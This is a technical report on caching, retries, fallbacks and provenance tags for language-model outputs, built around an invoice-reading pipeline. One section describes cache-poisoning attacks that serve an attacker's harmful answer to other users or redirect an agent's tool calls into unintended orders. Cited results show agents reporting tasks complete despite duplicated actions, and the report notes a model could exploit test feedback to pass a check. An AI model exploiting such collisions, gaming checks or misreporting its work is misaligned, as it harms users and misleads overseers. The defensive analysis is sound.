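Under strict error limits, the cache serves few requests. Xin and Abouelseoud's copy of vCache, with δ at 1%, served only 1.2% of the chatbot prompts from the cache. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) gives 6.7% for vCache on LM Arena prompts at the same limit. The difference may be partly because Xin and Abouelseoud stored every request, which left fewer comparisons for each entry. In the 6.7% run, vCache made only 57% of the errors it was allowed. A newer method, Surplus, raised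 the share served from the cache from 6.7% to 8.5% on those prompts, and from 5.4% to 12.3% on web searches. *MVR-cache* (2026) also reports more hits than vCache under the same limit, but its method needs some training beforehand.

Another approach is to have a small model check doubtful matches before the cache serves them. Xin and Abouelseoud found that this adds roughly 9 to 19 milliseconds per request. An off-the-shelf checker helped a little on chatbot prompts but hurt results on web searches. After training on examples from the same kind of traffic, it beat a fixed threshold at all 18 settings they tried, across three data sets. But on several years of tweets to Comcast's support account, training made the checker worse. The share of reusable matches had risen from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% in the test period, so the checker had learned from traffic that differed from the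 test traffic.

### Deliberate false matches

An attacker can also cause a false match on purpose, as *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes. The attacker sends a request that gets the model to write a harmful answer, the cache stores the answer, and another user's harmless request later retrieves it. The attacker only needs to be able to send requests and doesn't need access to the cache's storage.

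Zhang and colleagues argue that semantic caches are vulnerable by design. Secure systems often use keys that change completely when the input changes slightly, so that nobody can easily find two inputs with the same key. A semantic cache needs similar requests to have similar keys so that it can match them. In their tests, deliberate collisions retrieved the attacker's answer 86% of the time. The collisions could also redirect an agent's tool calls, and in one case study a financial agent carried out an order its user hadn't intended.

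Turning off the semantic cache stops these attacks but loses the savings from caching. *LaCache* (2026) reports a defence that blocked every attempt at one type of attack with almost no delay, but it does not address the other types. An answer planted by an attacker could still carry an accurate tag.

### How the web labels old answers

Web caches have the same problem with old copies of pages, and the web has standard labels for them. *HTTP Caching* (2022), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) also known as RFC 9111, contains the main rules. A server can send a "max-age" with a response, which is the number of seconds the response stays fresh before it becomes stale. The Age header gives the estimated number of seconds since the original server generated the response or last confirmed it. In the formula above, Age is t, and max-age is a rough judgement about r by someone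 who should know how often the content changes. If the Age header is present, the original server didn't produce the response for this request, but a response without the header may also have come from a cache.

The server can add "must-revalidate" if a stale copy could do real damage. A cache that can't reach the server must then return an error instead of the old copy. The IETF gives the example of "a silently unexecuted financial transaction".

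For less critical content, a server can instead let a cache serve a stale response when the server fails. *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (RFC 5861; Nottingham, 2010) defines "stale-if-error" for this purpose. In its example, a response stays fresh for 600 seconds and can be served for another 1,200 if the server returns an error. After 900 seconds, the cache requests an update and gets a 500 error. It returns the old response, now both a cached result and a fallback result, with status 200 and an Age of 900. After 1,800 seconds, the cache has to pass the error on.

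According to a passage quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2010), stale responses should be "visibly stale", with a non-zero Age and a Warning header. Warning was a separate label for such problems, and the reference site http.dev lists its codes, including 110 for "Response is Stale" and 111 for "Revalidation Failed". Yet Nottingham's own example has an Age header and no Warning.

The IETF dropped Warning in 2022. It explained that few systems generated the header or showed it to users, that Age and other headers already carried much of the information, and that the rest was "entirely advisory". In practice, caches weren't adding it at all. Age and max-age survived, and caches use them to determine whether they may serve a response. A "cached" tag on a model's output could easily be dropped too if no program acts on it. If the invoice company's code blocked payment whenever an account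 number lacked a recent date, someone would notice a missing tag the same day.

*The Cache-Status HTTP Response Header Field* (Nottingham, RFC 9211) defines a newer header that describes what each cache did. Its example "hit; ttl=-412" means that the cache served a stored response 412 seconds after it went stale. Each cache on the route can add its own entry and should keep the earlier ones. Adding the header is optional, and operators may withhold it because it can help attackers probe a cache.

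Cloudflare's AI gateway has a header that shows whether an answer came from the cache. Its glossary lists every header the gateway supports, and none gives the answer's age. A program can tell from these headers that an account number is cached, but not whether it is an hour or a month old.

### Two copies are not two opinions

Suppose the company reads every invoice twice and pays only if the readings agree. The primary model misreads 0.2% of invoices. If its errors were independent, both readings would be wrong on about 4 invoices in a million. With a cache in front of the model, the second reading is a copy of the first, so the two always agree and both are wrong on 2,000 invoices in a million. Two fresh readings wouldn't be fully independent either, because a smudged digit can cause an error both times, but they can differ, which would stop the payment.

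Dai and colleagues point out that many programs rely on repeated answers being independent, for example to estimate how uncertain a model is. Their tool, Mnimi, lets the programmer state whether repeated calls should return the same answer or new ones. It stores a series of answers to each prompt. When a program needs independent answers, Mnimi returns only those the program hasn't used yet, and calls the model when they run out. In a test on 100 programming problems, repeating a $1.10 run from the cache cost nothing, and doubling the number of generated programs cost $0.84, half the price of starting again.

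A simple cache can also make a retry useless. If an acceptance test rejects an answer that the cache has already stored, and the program sends the same request again, the cache returns the rejected answer.

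## Retried results: when an answer is accepted after failed attempts

When a retry does reach the model, the reliability of the new answer depends on why the program retried. Either a transport fault, such as a dropped connection, a timeout or a rate limit, kept a usable answer from coming back, or an answer came back and the acceptance test rejected it. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark about proposed changes to libraries of formal mathematics, documents separate policies for the two cases. Its harness resends a request up to three times after a transient fault and handles the repair of unusable answers elsewhere. A program that handles both cases in one loop and records only the number of retries loses the reason for each retry.

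### Retries after a transport fault

If faults occur at random, an answer that arrives after two dropped connections is as reliable as one that arrives on the first attempt. Rate-limit errors probably have almost as little bearing on reliability, since they depend mostly on how much else the caller is sending.

A time limit cuts off hard requests more often than easy ones, because models tend to write longer responses to hard ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses were longer than correct ones for nearly all the models it examined, even when responses were well below the maximum length.

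In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 255 puzzles, with a 600-second limit on each call. They then re-ran some of the puzzles on which Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 had returned nothing, mostly because of timeouts. Adding 12 recovered answers lowered Kimi K3's accuracy from 65.0% to 62.9%, and adding 26 lowered Grok 4.7's from 55.0% to 50.6%. Together with the paper's error counts, these percentages imply that only 3 of the 12 and 4 of the 26 recovered answers were right, a much lower rate than for the original answers, though the samples are small.

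ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes the same pattern in an older model, OpenAI's o3. At its highest reasoning setting, o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. At the medium setting, it scored 53% on the whole set. The puzzles it didn't answer at the highest setting tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed.

A modest difference in timeout rates between easy and hard requests can make retried answers much less accurate than first-attempt ones, even if no test rejects any answers. Suppose 80% of requests are easy, with each attempt right 90% of the time, and 20% are hard, with each attempt right 10% of the time. If 1% of easy attempts and 10% of hard ones time out, about 75% of the answers that arrive on the first attempt are right, but only about 34% of those that arrive on the second.

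### Retries after a rejected answer

The next example uses the same mix of requests, with an acceptance test and no timeouts. The test passes every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. The program resends a request whenever the test rejects the answer, and attempts at the same request are independent.

An easy request gets a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong answer that passes 3% of the time (0.1 × 0.3), so the test rejects the remaining 7%. For a hard request the figures are 10%, 27% and 63%. On the first attempt, the share of accepted answers that are right is

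(0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10) / (0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.37) = 0.740 / 0.818 = 90%

A rejection is evidence that the request is hard. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a request is hard after one rejection is

(0.2 × 0.63) / (0.2 × 0.63 + 0.8 × 0.07) = 0.126 / 0.182 = 69%

Therefore, 69% of the requests in the second attempt are hard, up from 20% in the first. The same calculation with this mix gives 64% for answers accepted on the second attempt. After another rejection, 95% of the remaining requests are hard, and the figure for answers accepted on the third attempt drops to 35%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 requests over the three attempts.

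| Attempt | Easy requests | Hard requests | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 740 | 78 | 90% |
| 2 | 56 | 126 | 63 | 35.7 | 64% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 79.4 | 11.5 | 21.6 | 35% |

With further attempts the figure approaches 27%, which is 0.10 / 0.37, the value for hard requests alone.

The fall comes entirely from the mix of requests. If every request were equally hard, with each attempt right 74% of the time, then on every attempt the test would accept 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.3 = 81.8% of answers, and 0.74 / 0.818 = 90% of those would be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general result that for a single task, *a*/*s* of accepted answers are right however many attempts the program makes, where *a* is the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the probability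 that it is accepted.

A better test slows the fall, but the attempt number matters unless the test passes no wrong answers. If the test passed only 5% of wrong answers, the three figures would be 98%, 91% and 76%.

Retrying can still be worthwhile. Allowing three attempts instead of one raises the number of right answers from 740 to about 815 and cuts unanswered requests from 182 to 50, but it also raises the number of accepted wrong answers from 78 to 135. If a downstream step receives only the fact that the test accepted an answer, it can use only the overall reliability of 86%, which is far too high for third-attempt answers.

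The effect can appear even with a very accurate model. Suppose 1% of the invoice company's scans are smudged, and the primary model misreads 15% of those and 0.05% of the clean ones, which gives its usual error rate of about 0.2%. Say the company's check on the line-item total catches half of all misreadings, since it can't detect a wrong account number. About 1 in 1,000 readings accepted on the first attempt is wrong, compared with about 60 in 1,000 accepted on the second, because three quarters of the rejected scans are smudged. Only about one invoice in a thousand needs a second attempt, so re-checking every retried invoice would take very little work.

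### What experiments have found

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this effect in short programming tasks. Each task in the HumanEval benchmark has a few unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs. The study used these as the acceptance test and a much larger hidden set of tests to determine whether a program was correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list. It passed the unit tests because they contained only whole numbers, but failed the hidden tests because it converted decimals to integers.

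The share of false positives (wrong programs that passed) rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the last. Stroebl and colleagues attribute the rise to the tasks, most of which were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The easy ones dropped out after a few attempts, leaving mostly hard ones.

They also assigned a penalty to false positives. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for making more attempts. In the worked example above, the best limit is one attempt at that penalty, and two if the penalty equals the reward.

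These were 2024 models tested on simple code, and the rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models. Later work supports the general result with other models and tasks. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved problems from a competition mathematics set 27% of the time on average. Based on the measured solve rates, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 61% of the problems, compared with 96% if all problems were equally hard. The difference arises because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

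Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, directly measured false positives by number of attempts. They had the model Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems up to eight times and accepted responses whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematics PhDs then judged 100 accepted responses from each of three groups, without knowing which group a response came from. They found 28% false positives for problems that produced both a pass and a failure within two attempts, 35% for those that needed three or four, and 49% for those that needed five to eight. The difference between 28% and 35% is within sampling error, but the rise from 28% to 49% is not. Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected rate rises with the attempt number if difficulty varies smoothly between tasks, so the result doesn't depend on having just two kinds of request.

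Many of the false positives had the right final number but unsound reasoning, so a company that needs only the number would count fewer errors. The 28% is also not a first-attempt rate, because that group excludes problems the model got right both times.

Changing the model or adding judges helps less than expected. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on the same problems, so when the first model's answer to a hard request is rejected, the request is often hard for the fallback model too. On another mathematics set, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight AI judges. Iyengar also found that more capable models make fewer errors overall, but their wrong answers pass tests more often. A company that measured its test on last year's model could therefore underestimate the share of the new model's errors that pass.

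Real tests also reject some right answers, and a retry can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a fraction π of the answers a test flags are wrong, and retrying fixes a fraction R of those but turns a fraction D of the right ones wrong. Retrying every flagged answer helps only if πR is greater than (1 − π)D. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tried this on 1,319 questions. Replacing every flagged answer gained 8 questions, and the best policy gained 15, which was not statistically significant.

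### When the retry is a different request

The calculation above assumes that each attempt repeats the same request. Retries often have to change the request, because at temperature zero, the setting that removes random word choice, a model tends to give the same answer again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, got identical programs every time at temperature zero and had to raise the temperature for retries. *ContraPrompt* (2026) uses an even higher temperature, 1.0, for the same reason and adds feedback on the last failure to the prompt.

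Verma tested whether showing small models their mistakes helps them on retries, using 378 programming tasks and allowing up to eight retries. One version sent the same request again, another added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, and a third also included the test output. The smallest model eventually solved 74.9% of the tasks with plain resending and 68.8% with either kind of feedback. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, the differences were too small to be significant.

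Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they did not see it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports a similar effect in small agents, where leaving a failed tool call in the conversation raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. But deleting the failed call and starting again from the same context led to even more repetition. Temperature may explain the apparent conflict, since Verma's clean retries had enough randomness to produce something new. Neither study shows how the largest current models behave.

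In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that moving the same error message to a different place in the conversation also changed whether 13 open models retried, corrected the call or stopped. Even a retry without feedback may use new instructions. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which studies programs that control robots, the plain retry has its own prompt, which originally mentioned a repair plan even when there was no feedback.

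The effects of a changed prompt are hard to separate from those of selection. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models a failed attempt as contaminating the next one. Its main evidence is a coding agent that solved 76.1% of real software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, where independent attempts would give 98.6%. Yang infers that contamination cut the success rate of later attempts to 11.3%. But the problems left after a first failure are also harder, which could produce the same figure without contamination. The paper's own data on fresh restarts support this explanation, where another agent solved 33.2% on one attempt and 49.5% within five, although independence predicts 86.7%. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that debugging becomes rapidly less effective with each attempt, and selection could account for part of that too.

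Feedback adds another risk, because the model can use it to work out how to pass the test. If the harness reports that the line items are €90 short of the total, the model might re-read the page or change a digit to make the sum work. In the worked example, if feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that pass from 30% to 60% and did nothing else, the reliability of accepted second attempts would fall from 64% to 47%.

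### Steps that act twice

Resending a payment can move the money twice, whereas resending a request for text only costs a little money. If the invoice pipeline's last step times out, the program can't determine whether the bank never received the order, paid but the reply was lost, or is about to pay.

Retrying after a rejected answer can repeat actions that already succeeded. Suppose an agent enters an invoice in the accounts and then writes a summary that fails the acceptance test. If the harness reruns the whole step, the accounts may contain the invoice twice.

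In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions, using simulated services for billing, email and similar work. After a timeout in which the action had succeeded but the reply was lost, six frontier models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because checking doesn't help when the service has no record of the action yet. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%.

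In Li's tests, every action happened exactly once in 72% of runs, but this fell to 50% with software that resends failed actions before the model sees the error. Agents rarely noticed duplicates, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one. Li injected the faults deliberately, so these figures show what happens after a fault, not how often duplicates occur in normal use.

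The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller creates for one intended action and sends with every attempt. The receiver stores the outcome under the key. If the same key arrives again, the receiver returns the stored outcome without repeating the action. When every simulated service accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with requests still in progress, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, and both duplicated the action.

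Li's billing service, like the payment company Stripe, rejects a repeated key if the request's details have changed, and a model asked to write a payment order again may well word the reference differently. It is safer for the harness to save the first order and resend it unchanged. If the company built its keys from the invoice number as the model read it, and the model read the number differently on a retry, the retry would get a new key and the invoice could be paid twice. Building the key from an identifier for the scanned file would avoid this.

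Idempotency keys have no settled web standard. Jena and Dalal (2025) propose one through the IETF in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, but their October 2025 text was still a draft, set to expire in April 2026.

Durable-execution systems let a long program survive crashes by logging the result of each step as it finishes. After a crash, the program runs again from the start, but the system supplies the logged results instead of repeating the finished steps. Li mentions an agent tool called AgentRewind that treats outside calls this way. A crash between an action and its log entry still leaves the outcome unknown, so payments need keys as well. The log should also keep each answer's provenance tag, because otherwise a replayed third-attempt reading could look like a first-attempt one with a new timestamp.

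### What a tag needs to include

An attempt count alone is not enough to judge how reliable an answer is. In the worked example, an answer accepted on the third attempt is 90% likely to be right if the first two failed because of random connection faults, but 35% likely if they were rejected. The tag must therefore record the cause of each retry as well as the count, with timeouts listed separately from other faults. A count kept by the harness may also leave out retries made by the gateway.

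The tag should also identify the acceptance test and its version, since the 35% becomes 76% with a test that passes 5% of wrong answers instead of 30%. It should record whether the prompt or temperature changed between attempts and whether the model received the test's feedback, because reliability figures measured on plain retries may not apply. If the program switches to a backup model after two rejections, the tag on the backup's answer should still record them, because the request is probably still hard.

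## What a provenance tag should record

A downstream step needs more than the details of each retry. A field is worth including in the tag if its value would affect someone's decision.

Suppose the primary model's first reading of an invoice fails the check on the line-item total, and its second attempt times out. The harness then switches to the backup model, whose reading passes the check. A tag on that reading might look like this:

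| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Tag format | version 1 |
| Output identifier | reading-58213 |
| Origin | fallback: yes; cached: no; retried: yes |
| Model requested | primary model, March version, provider A |
| Model that answered | backup model, June version, provider B |
| Time of generation | 12 November 2026, 09:14:37 UTC |
| Attempts by the harness | 1: primary, rejected by the test; 2: primary, timed out; 3: backup, accepted |
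| Attempts by the gateway | unknown |
| Reason for leaving the primary | two failed attempts |
| Changes to the request | none |
| Acceptance test | line-item total, version 4: passed |
| Output hash | 7c1e…09ab (shortened) |
| Parents | scan-90417 |

The origin flags show that the primary model's 99.8% accuracy doesn't apply to this reading. The backup's 97% is probably too high, because the reading followed a rejection and the scan is likely to be smudged.

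A tag should record the name of the model that answered, so that readers know which measured accuracy to start from. Comparing that name with the model requested can also reveal a substitution that no flag recorded. The provider's name helps distinguish a switch to another model from a retry of the same model at another provider. The tag should also include the model's version, because a provider can change the model behind a name, as DeepSeek planned to do.

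The time of generation is when the model wrote the output, even if a cache serves it later. The tag should store this time rather than the output's age, because a stored age goes out of date. The deciding step can then calculate the age and judge whether, for example, a cached bank account is recent enough or needs a new lookup.

If the gateway doesn't report its own attempts, the right value for that entry is "unknown", because a 1 would be a guess.

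A tag should record why the primary model's result wasn't used, because the reason affects whether it is worth waiting to try again. After an outage, the company can hold the invoice and retry it on the primary model tomorrow. If the invoice is too long for the primary model's context window, waiting won't help, so a person might as well read it today.

"Changes to the request" covers the input as well as the prompt, settings and feedback, since a program might shrink or remove an image before retrying.

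The tag needs at least three possible values for the acceptance test (passed, failed and not run), because a program can use an untested answer. The company can use the test's name to work out what it still needs to check before it pays, including the account number in this case.

A hash is a short string computed from the output, and in practice any change to the output changes the hash. If a downstream step recomputes the hash and gets a different value from the one in the tag, the text is no longer the one the tag describes, perhaps because another step reformatted a date.

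The tag needs the output identifier as well as the hash. Two fresh readings that agree have the same hash but different identifiers, whereas a cached copy should have the same identifier as the original, so that nobody counts it as a separate reading. This works only if the cache keeps the original identifier, and OpenRouter's cache doesn't.

The tag should record an output's parents, which are the identifiers of the outputs and sources used to produce it. If the company discovers that someone scanned the wrong page, it can use these identifiers to find every reading, match and payment that depended on that scan.

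### Facts and verdicts

Industrial control systems label doubtful measurements in a similar way. OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between machines and the software that monitors them, uses two bits of its 32-bit status codes to grade a result as good, uncertain or bad. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, requires receiving software to check the code before using a result, to take care with uncertain results and never to use bad ones.

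More specific codes give the cause. These are the closest to the cases here, from the OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes*:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable | Contact with the source has failed, and this is the last good value |
| Uncertain_LastUsableValue | Whatever was updating the value has stopped doing so |
| Uncertain_SubstituteValue | Someone manually overwrote the value |
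| Good_LocalOverride | Someone overrode the value, typically after disconnecting the input |
| Uncertain_SubNormal | The value comes from several sources, and too few of them are good |

The first code is the closest match to an old answer served from a cache during an outage. Its timestamp shows when the server last checked the connection, and the time the value was last confirmed is lost. An old value can therefore have a recent timestamp, like a cached answer with a new creation time. The OPC Foundation rules out using the second code as a warning about age, although it looks like one, and expects receivers to detect stale data from timestamps.

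IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, records a value's validity and the reasons for it in separate fields. In IEC's *Communication networks and systems in substations* (2003), the `validity` of a value is good, invalid or questionable. A receiver must not use an invalid value and must decide for itself whether to use a questionable one. Another field, `source`, is either "process", for a value from the equipment, or "substituted". A third marker, `oldData`, makes the value questionable. In the newer text (IEC, 2020), it applies when no update has arrived within a set interval, which an allowed-age attribute may define. According to LF Energy's *Quality information*, this includes equipment that fails silently and stops sending data.

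In both standards the sender supplies a verdict, so a receiver can act without information about the cause. This makes sense when most receivers need the same decision. With model outputs, the sender often has no information about how someone will use the answer. The backup's reading of an invoice may be good enough for a chart of monthly spending but not for a payment. Verdicts can also be hard to assign consistently. Good_LocalOverride and Uncertain_SubstituteValue can both describe a value that a person entered by hand, even though their verdicts differ. A provenance tag should therefore record what happened and leave the verdict to the receiver.

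### One label or several

A result can be both cached and from a fallback, so a single origin label is not enough. Hystrix, a Java library from Netflix that wraps calls to services that might fail, handles this well. Netflix's *HystrixCommand* documents two separate checks, `isResponseFromFallback()` and `isResponseFromCache()`, that a program can make after a call. Other checks give the reason for a fallback:

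- `isResponseTimedOut()` covers timeouts.
- `isResponseShortCircuited()` covers calls that Hystrix didn't attempt because its circuit breaker, which blocks calls to an unhealthy service, was open.
- `isResponseRejected()` covers calls that Hystrix turned away because a limit on simultaneous work was full.

A program can also get a list of every event during the call, such as a timeout or a failure. But `isSuccessfulExecution()` returns true for both fresh and cached responses, so a program that checks only that result can't distinguish them.

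According to a comment in the Hystrix source code, reproduced on yawk.at, a cached response shares the original call's record of what happened, while the "from cache" flag belongs only to the new call. A cached copy of a fallback answer should therefore carry both the fallback and cache labels.

IEC 61850 can also mark a value as both substituted and old, since `source` and `oldData` are separate. An OPC UA status code holds only one specific cause, so it can't report a value as both a substitute and the last usable one.

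Another reason to record the name of the model that answered is that two different kinds of result can be flagged as both cached and fallback. One is a cached copy of the backup model's reading. The other is an old reading by the primary model that a gateway serves because the provider is down. For a scanned page, the primary's old reading is still 99.8% reliable, while the backup's is 97% reliable.

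"Primary" doesn't need its own flag, because a program can infer it from the other fields, and a separate flag could contradict them.

### Linking an output to its inputs

W3C's PROV standard gives a general way to record parents. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. In the invoice pipeline, the scan is an entity, the model call is an activity that *used* the scan, and the model is an agent. The reading is an entity that *wasGeneratedBy* the call and *wasAttributedTo* the model.

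Using something is different from deriving a result from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. A harness records what it put into a prompt but can't determine for certain which parts affected the answer, so its list of parents is a list of what the model call used.

PROV can represent a fallback, though it has no special term for one. A record can link an activity to a plan, meaning the steps the agent intended to take, which helps people compare what happened with what should have happened. The plan would name the requested model, and the activity record would name the model that produced the output. PROV can also represent caching, because an activity generates an entity once and later activities can use it many times. A copy served a month later therefore keeps its original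 generation time.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to workflows that include AI agents. It adds AIAgent as a kind of agent, AgentTool and AIModelInvocation as activities, and Prompt and ResponseData as entities. It links each invocation to its prompt, its response and a description of the model, including its provider and temperature.

They tried this on a workflow that imitates one under development for 3D-printing metal parts. For each layer, a model chooses between scored options, and that choice feeds into the next layer's decision. If a choice looks wrong, a user can trace it back to the prompt, scores and sensor data, or forward to the layers it affected.

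None of the PROV-AGENT classes marks a fallback, cached or retried result. The software records model calls from inside the application, so if a gateway retried a call or switched models, the record would probably still show one ordinary invocation. A companion paper, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025), prints a sample record from a chemistry workflow, with the task's inputs, outputs, start and end times, and the status "FINISHED". A task that returned a fallback answer could easily have the same status.

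Recording parents also lets users look up details that a summary leaves out. UCAIug's *Propagation of detailQual*, an entry in a power-industry issue tracker, is about guidance that systems should not pass IEC 61850's detailed quality flags on to calculated values. A committee asked for an exception for phasors, which equipment calculates from sampled values, because their users need to know about quality problems in the samples. If a calculated value lists its parents, users can look up the parents' quality flags themselves.

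### Labels on single claims

*Substrate-Provenance Annotation Grammar for Large-Language-Model Output* (Morrison, August 2026) proposes labels for a different purpose, to show what evidence a model consulted for each claim. It defines a closed list of eight labels. Seven name a kind of outside evidence, such as the contents of a file, the results of a text search or a reply from an MCP service. The eighth, "unverified-inference", means that no evidence on the list supported the claim. Another label, "decayed-to-uncertainty", means that the system looked for support, but the observation became too old before the model made the claim.

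The IETF lists Morrison's text as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document with no RFC status, so it isn't a standard. It also doesn't cover fallback. If the backup model read the same file the primary would have read, its claim would get the same label.

Each label applies to a particular stretch of text or a field in structured output. It can also include an identifier for the observation and the time it took place. The receiver can then apply an admission rule, which counts how many different kinds of recent evidence support a claim:

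- The minimum is two if acting on the claim affects only the receiver's own systems.
- The minimum is three if the action has outside effects, such as a payment. The receiver must also repeat each observation and confirm it.

A label needs a time to count towards either minimum and an observation identifier to count towards three. Some observations, such as the identity of a program on a connection that has since closed, can never count towards three because nobody can confirm them later.

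The invoice company might have two kinds of evidence for a bank account number: the scanned file and a reply from its order system. Those would be enough to update its own accounts but not to pay the supplier. Morrison leaves the next step to the receiver, which could ask a person or discard the claim.

An important weakness of the rule is that it counts kinds of evidence that need not be independent. If someone saves a false sentence in a file, then opening the file, searching it and checking its version history are three kinds of evidence, and all three would support the sentence. Morrison makes the receiver responsible for choosing independent kinds.

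Labelling single claims makes sense for evidence, because one response can contain both a well-supported claim and a guess. A response usually has a single origin, because one call produced all of it. Exceptions include an answer that a second model finished and a currency that the program filled in by default. One tag per response, with extra entries for fields that have a different origin, would cover these cases without repeating the same record for every field.

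### Closed and open vocabularies

Morrison keeps the list closed so that a system can't invent a kind of evidence that always supports its own claims. A receiver that doesn't recognise a label must treat the claim as unverified. The OPC Foundation similarly forbids servers to define their own status codes and tells receivers to treat the one unassigned severity grade as bad. PROV, by contrast, lets users add types for their own field. This is useful when a person will interpret the record, but a payment program can't safely act on a type it wasn't programmed to handle.

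A closed list can have gaps. Morrison's list of eight labels omits "decayed-to-uncertainty", although the draft defines it separately. A program that recognised only the eight would treat it as "unverified-inference". Either label keeps the claim out, but "unverified-inference" would not tell the receiver that the system had looked for evidence.

People also extend closed lists when they need to. Berry noted in *Quality61850 Class does not match the definition of Quality in IEC 61850-7-2* that a related power-industry data model had a "defaulted" value for `source` that IEC 61850 lacks. The group kept the value and documented the difference. An invoice tag would also need such a value, for fields that a program fills in by default. The group's release notes also swapped the definitions Berry had proposed for two other attributes, "suspect" and "estimatorReplaced", so a program that followed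 the notes and one that followed the proposal would use the same words with different meanings.

The invoice tag should probably use a closed list for anything a program acts on, such as the reason for a fallback or the outcome of a test, and free text for further detail. The list should include "other", because new causes will appear. For example, few lists written before June 2026 would have had a term for a provider deliberately weakening an answer without changing models. A version number on the tag shows which list the sender used.

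### When the tag is missing

In the industrial standards, a missing label usually means that the value is good. For example, OPC UA's binary format leaves out the status code when a value is good. This is safe because the OPC Foundation specifies that each value begins with bits showing which fields are present, and that turning off the status bit means "good", so the sender still reports the status.

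IEC 61850's defaults are riskier. A message can leave out `source` if its value is "process", and "process" is also the default for equipment that doesn't support the field. A receiver therefore can't tell whether nobody substituted the value or the sender has no way to report substitution. Cognite's industrial data platform also treats a missing status code as good, according to its *Status codes* documentation.

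Treating a missing tag as "primary" would be a mistake, because many gateways and programs don't produce tags at all. The likely error rate of an untagged answer also depends on why the tag is missing. If the invoice company lost tags at random, untagged readings would have the overall error rate of 0.34%. If it lost them only when the backup model answered, the rate would be 3%, 15 times the primary model's.

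The second pattern is plausible because recovery code rarely runs and is easy to overlook. *aidaemon 0.11.5*, a personal AI agent that people use through chat apps, keeps a record of this kind with three fields: the final model, whether the program fell back, and the number of attempts. Before each call, the program sets these to the requested model, no fallback and one attempt. Most recovery paths then correct the record, but some don't.

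One of those paths handles requests with images. If the provider rejects the request, the program removes the images and tries again with the same model. It logs a warning but doesn't update the record. If this agent were reading a scanned invoice, the model could answer without having received the page, and the record would show a normal first-attempt answer. The program also doesn't count retries with a lower output limit. It overcounts when it skips a model because of a recent billing failure. If the first substitute answers, the program has made one call but records two.

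Starting every field at "unknown" would make these omissions visible. Each code path would have to set the fields it has values for. If a developer forgot a path, its fields would stay "unknown", which a downstream step could detect.

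## How tags are attached and where they are lost

The tag on an invoice reading has to pass through several pieces of software before the deciding step can use it. The gateway reports what it did, a client library (ready-made code for calling the service) turns the response into an object, and the harness copies part of that object into the next prompt. Any of the three can drop the tag while passing on the reading intact.

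### What gateways report

An HTTP response starts with headers, which are short named values, followed by a body, which contains the answer. LiteLLM's *Response Headers* lists headers for the numbers of retries and fallbacks. Another header identifies the deployment that answered, meaning one model at one provider as the operator set it up. The identifier is a string of letters and digits, so a program has to look up the model's name in the gateway's configuration. Another header gives the reason for a fallback, but the gateway sends it only if one of its own rate limits caused the fallback. If an outage at the provider caused it, the headers would show that a fallback had happened but not why.

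The model name in the response body is less reliable. An operator can offer a model under an alias, such as `my-chat-model` for `gpt-6-luna`, and LiteLLM often rewrites the body's `model` field to match the name the client requested. A program that detects fallbacks by comparing the requested and returned names could then miss one.

Cloudflare's AI Gateway uses the `cf-aig-step` header to show which model in the fallback chain answered: 0 for the first, 1 for the second, and so on. Its header glossary also lists `cf-aig-cache-status` for cache hits, but no header that counts retries. An output that the primary model produced on the gateway's fifth attempt would therefore look like a first-attempt output.

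OpenRouter names the answering model in the response body but omits other routing details by default. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes a request header that adds a record of the model requested, the attempts and any changes the gateway made. In its example, the gateway had compressed a conversation from 42 messages to 30 before sending it. That compression belongs in the tag's entry for changes to the request. If the caller misspells the header's value, the record stays off. The feature is experimental, and OpenRouter may rename or remove fields without notice.

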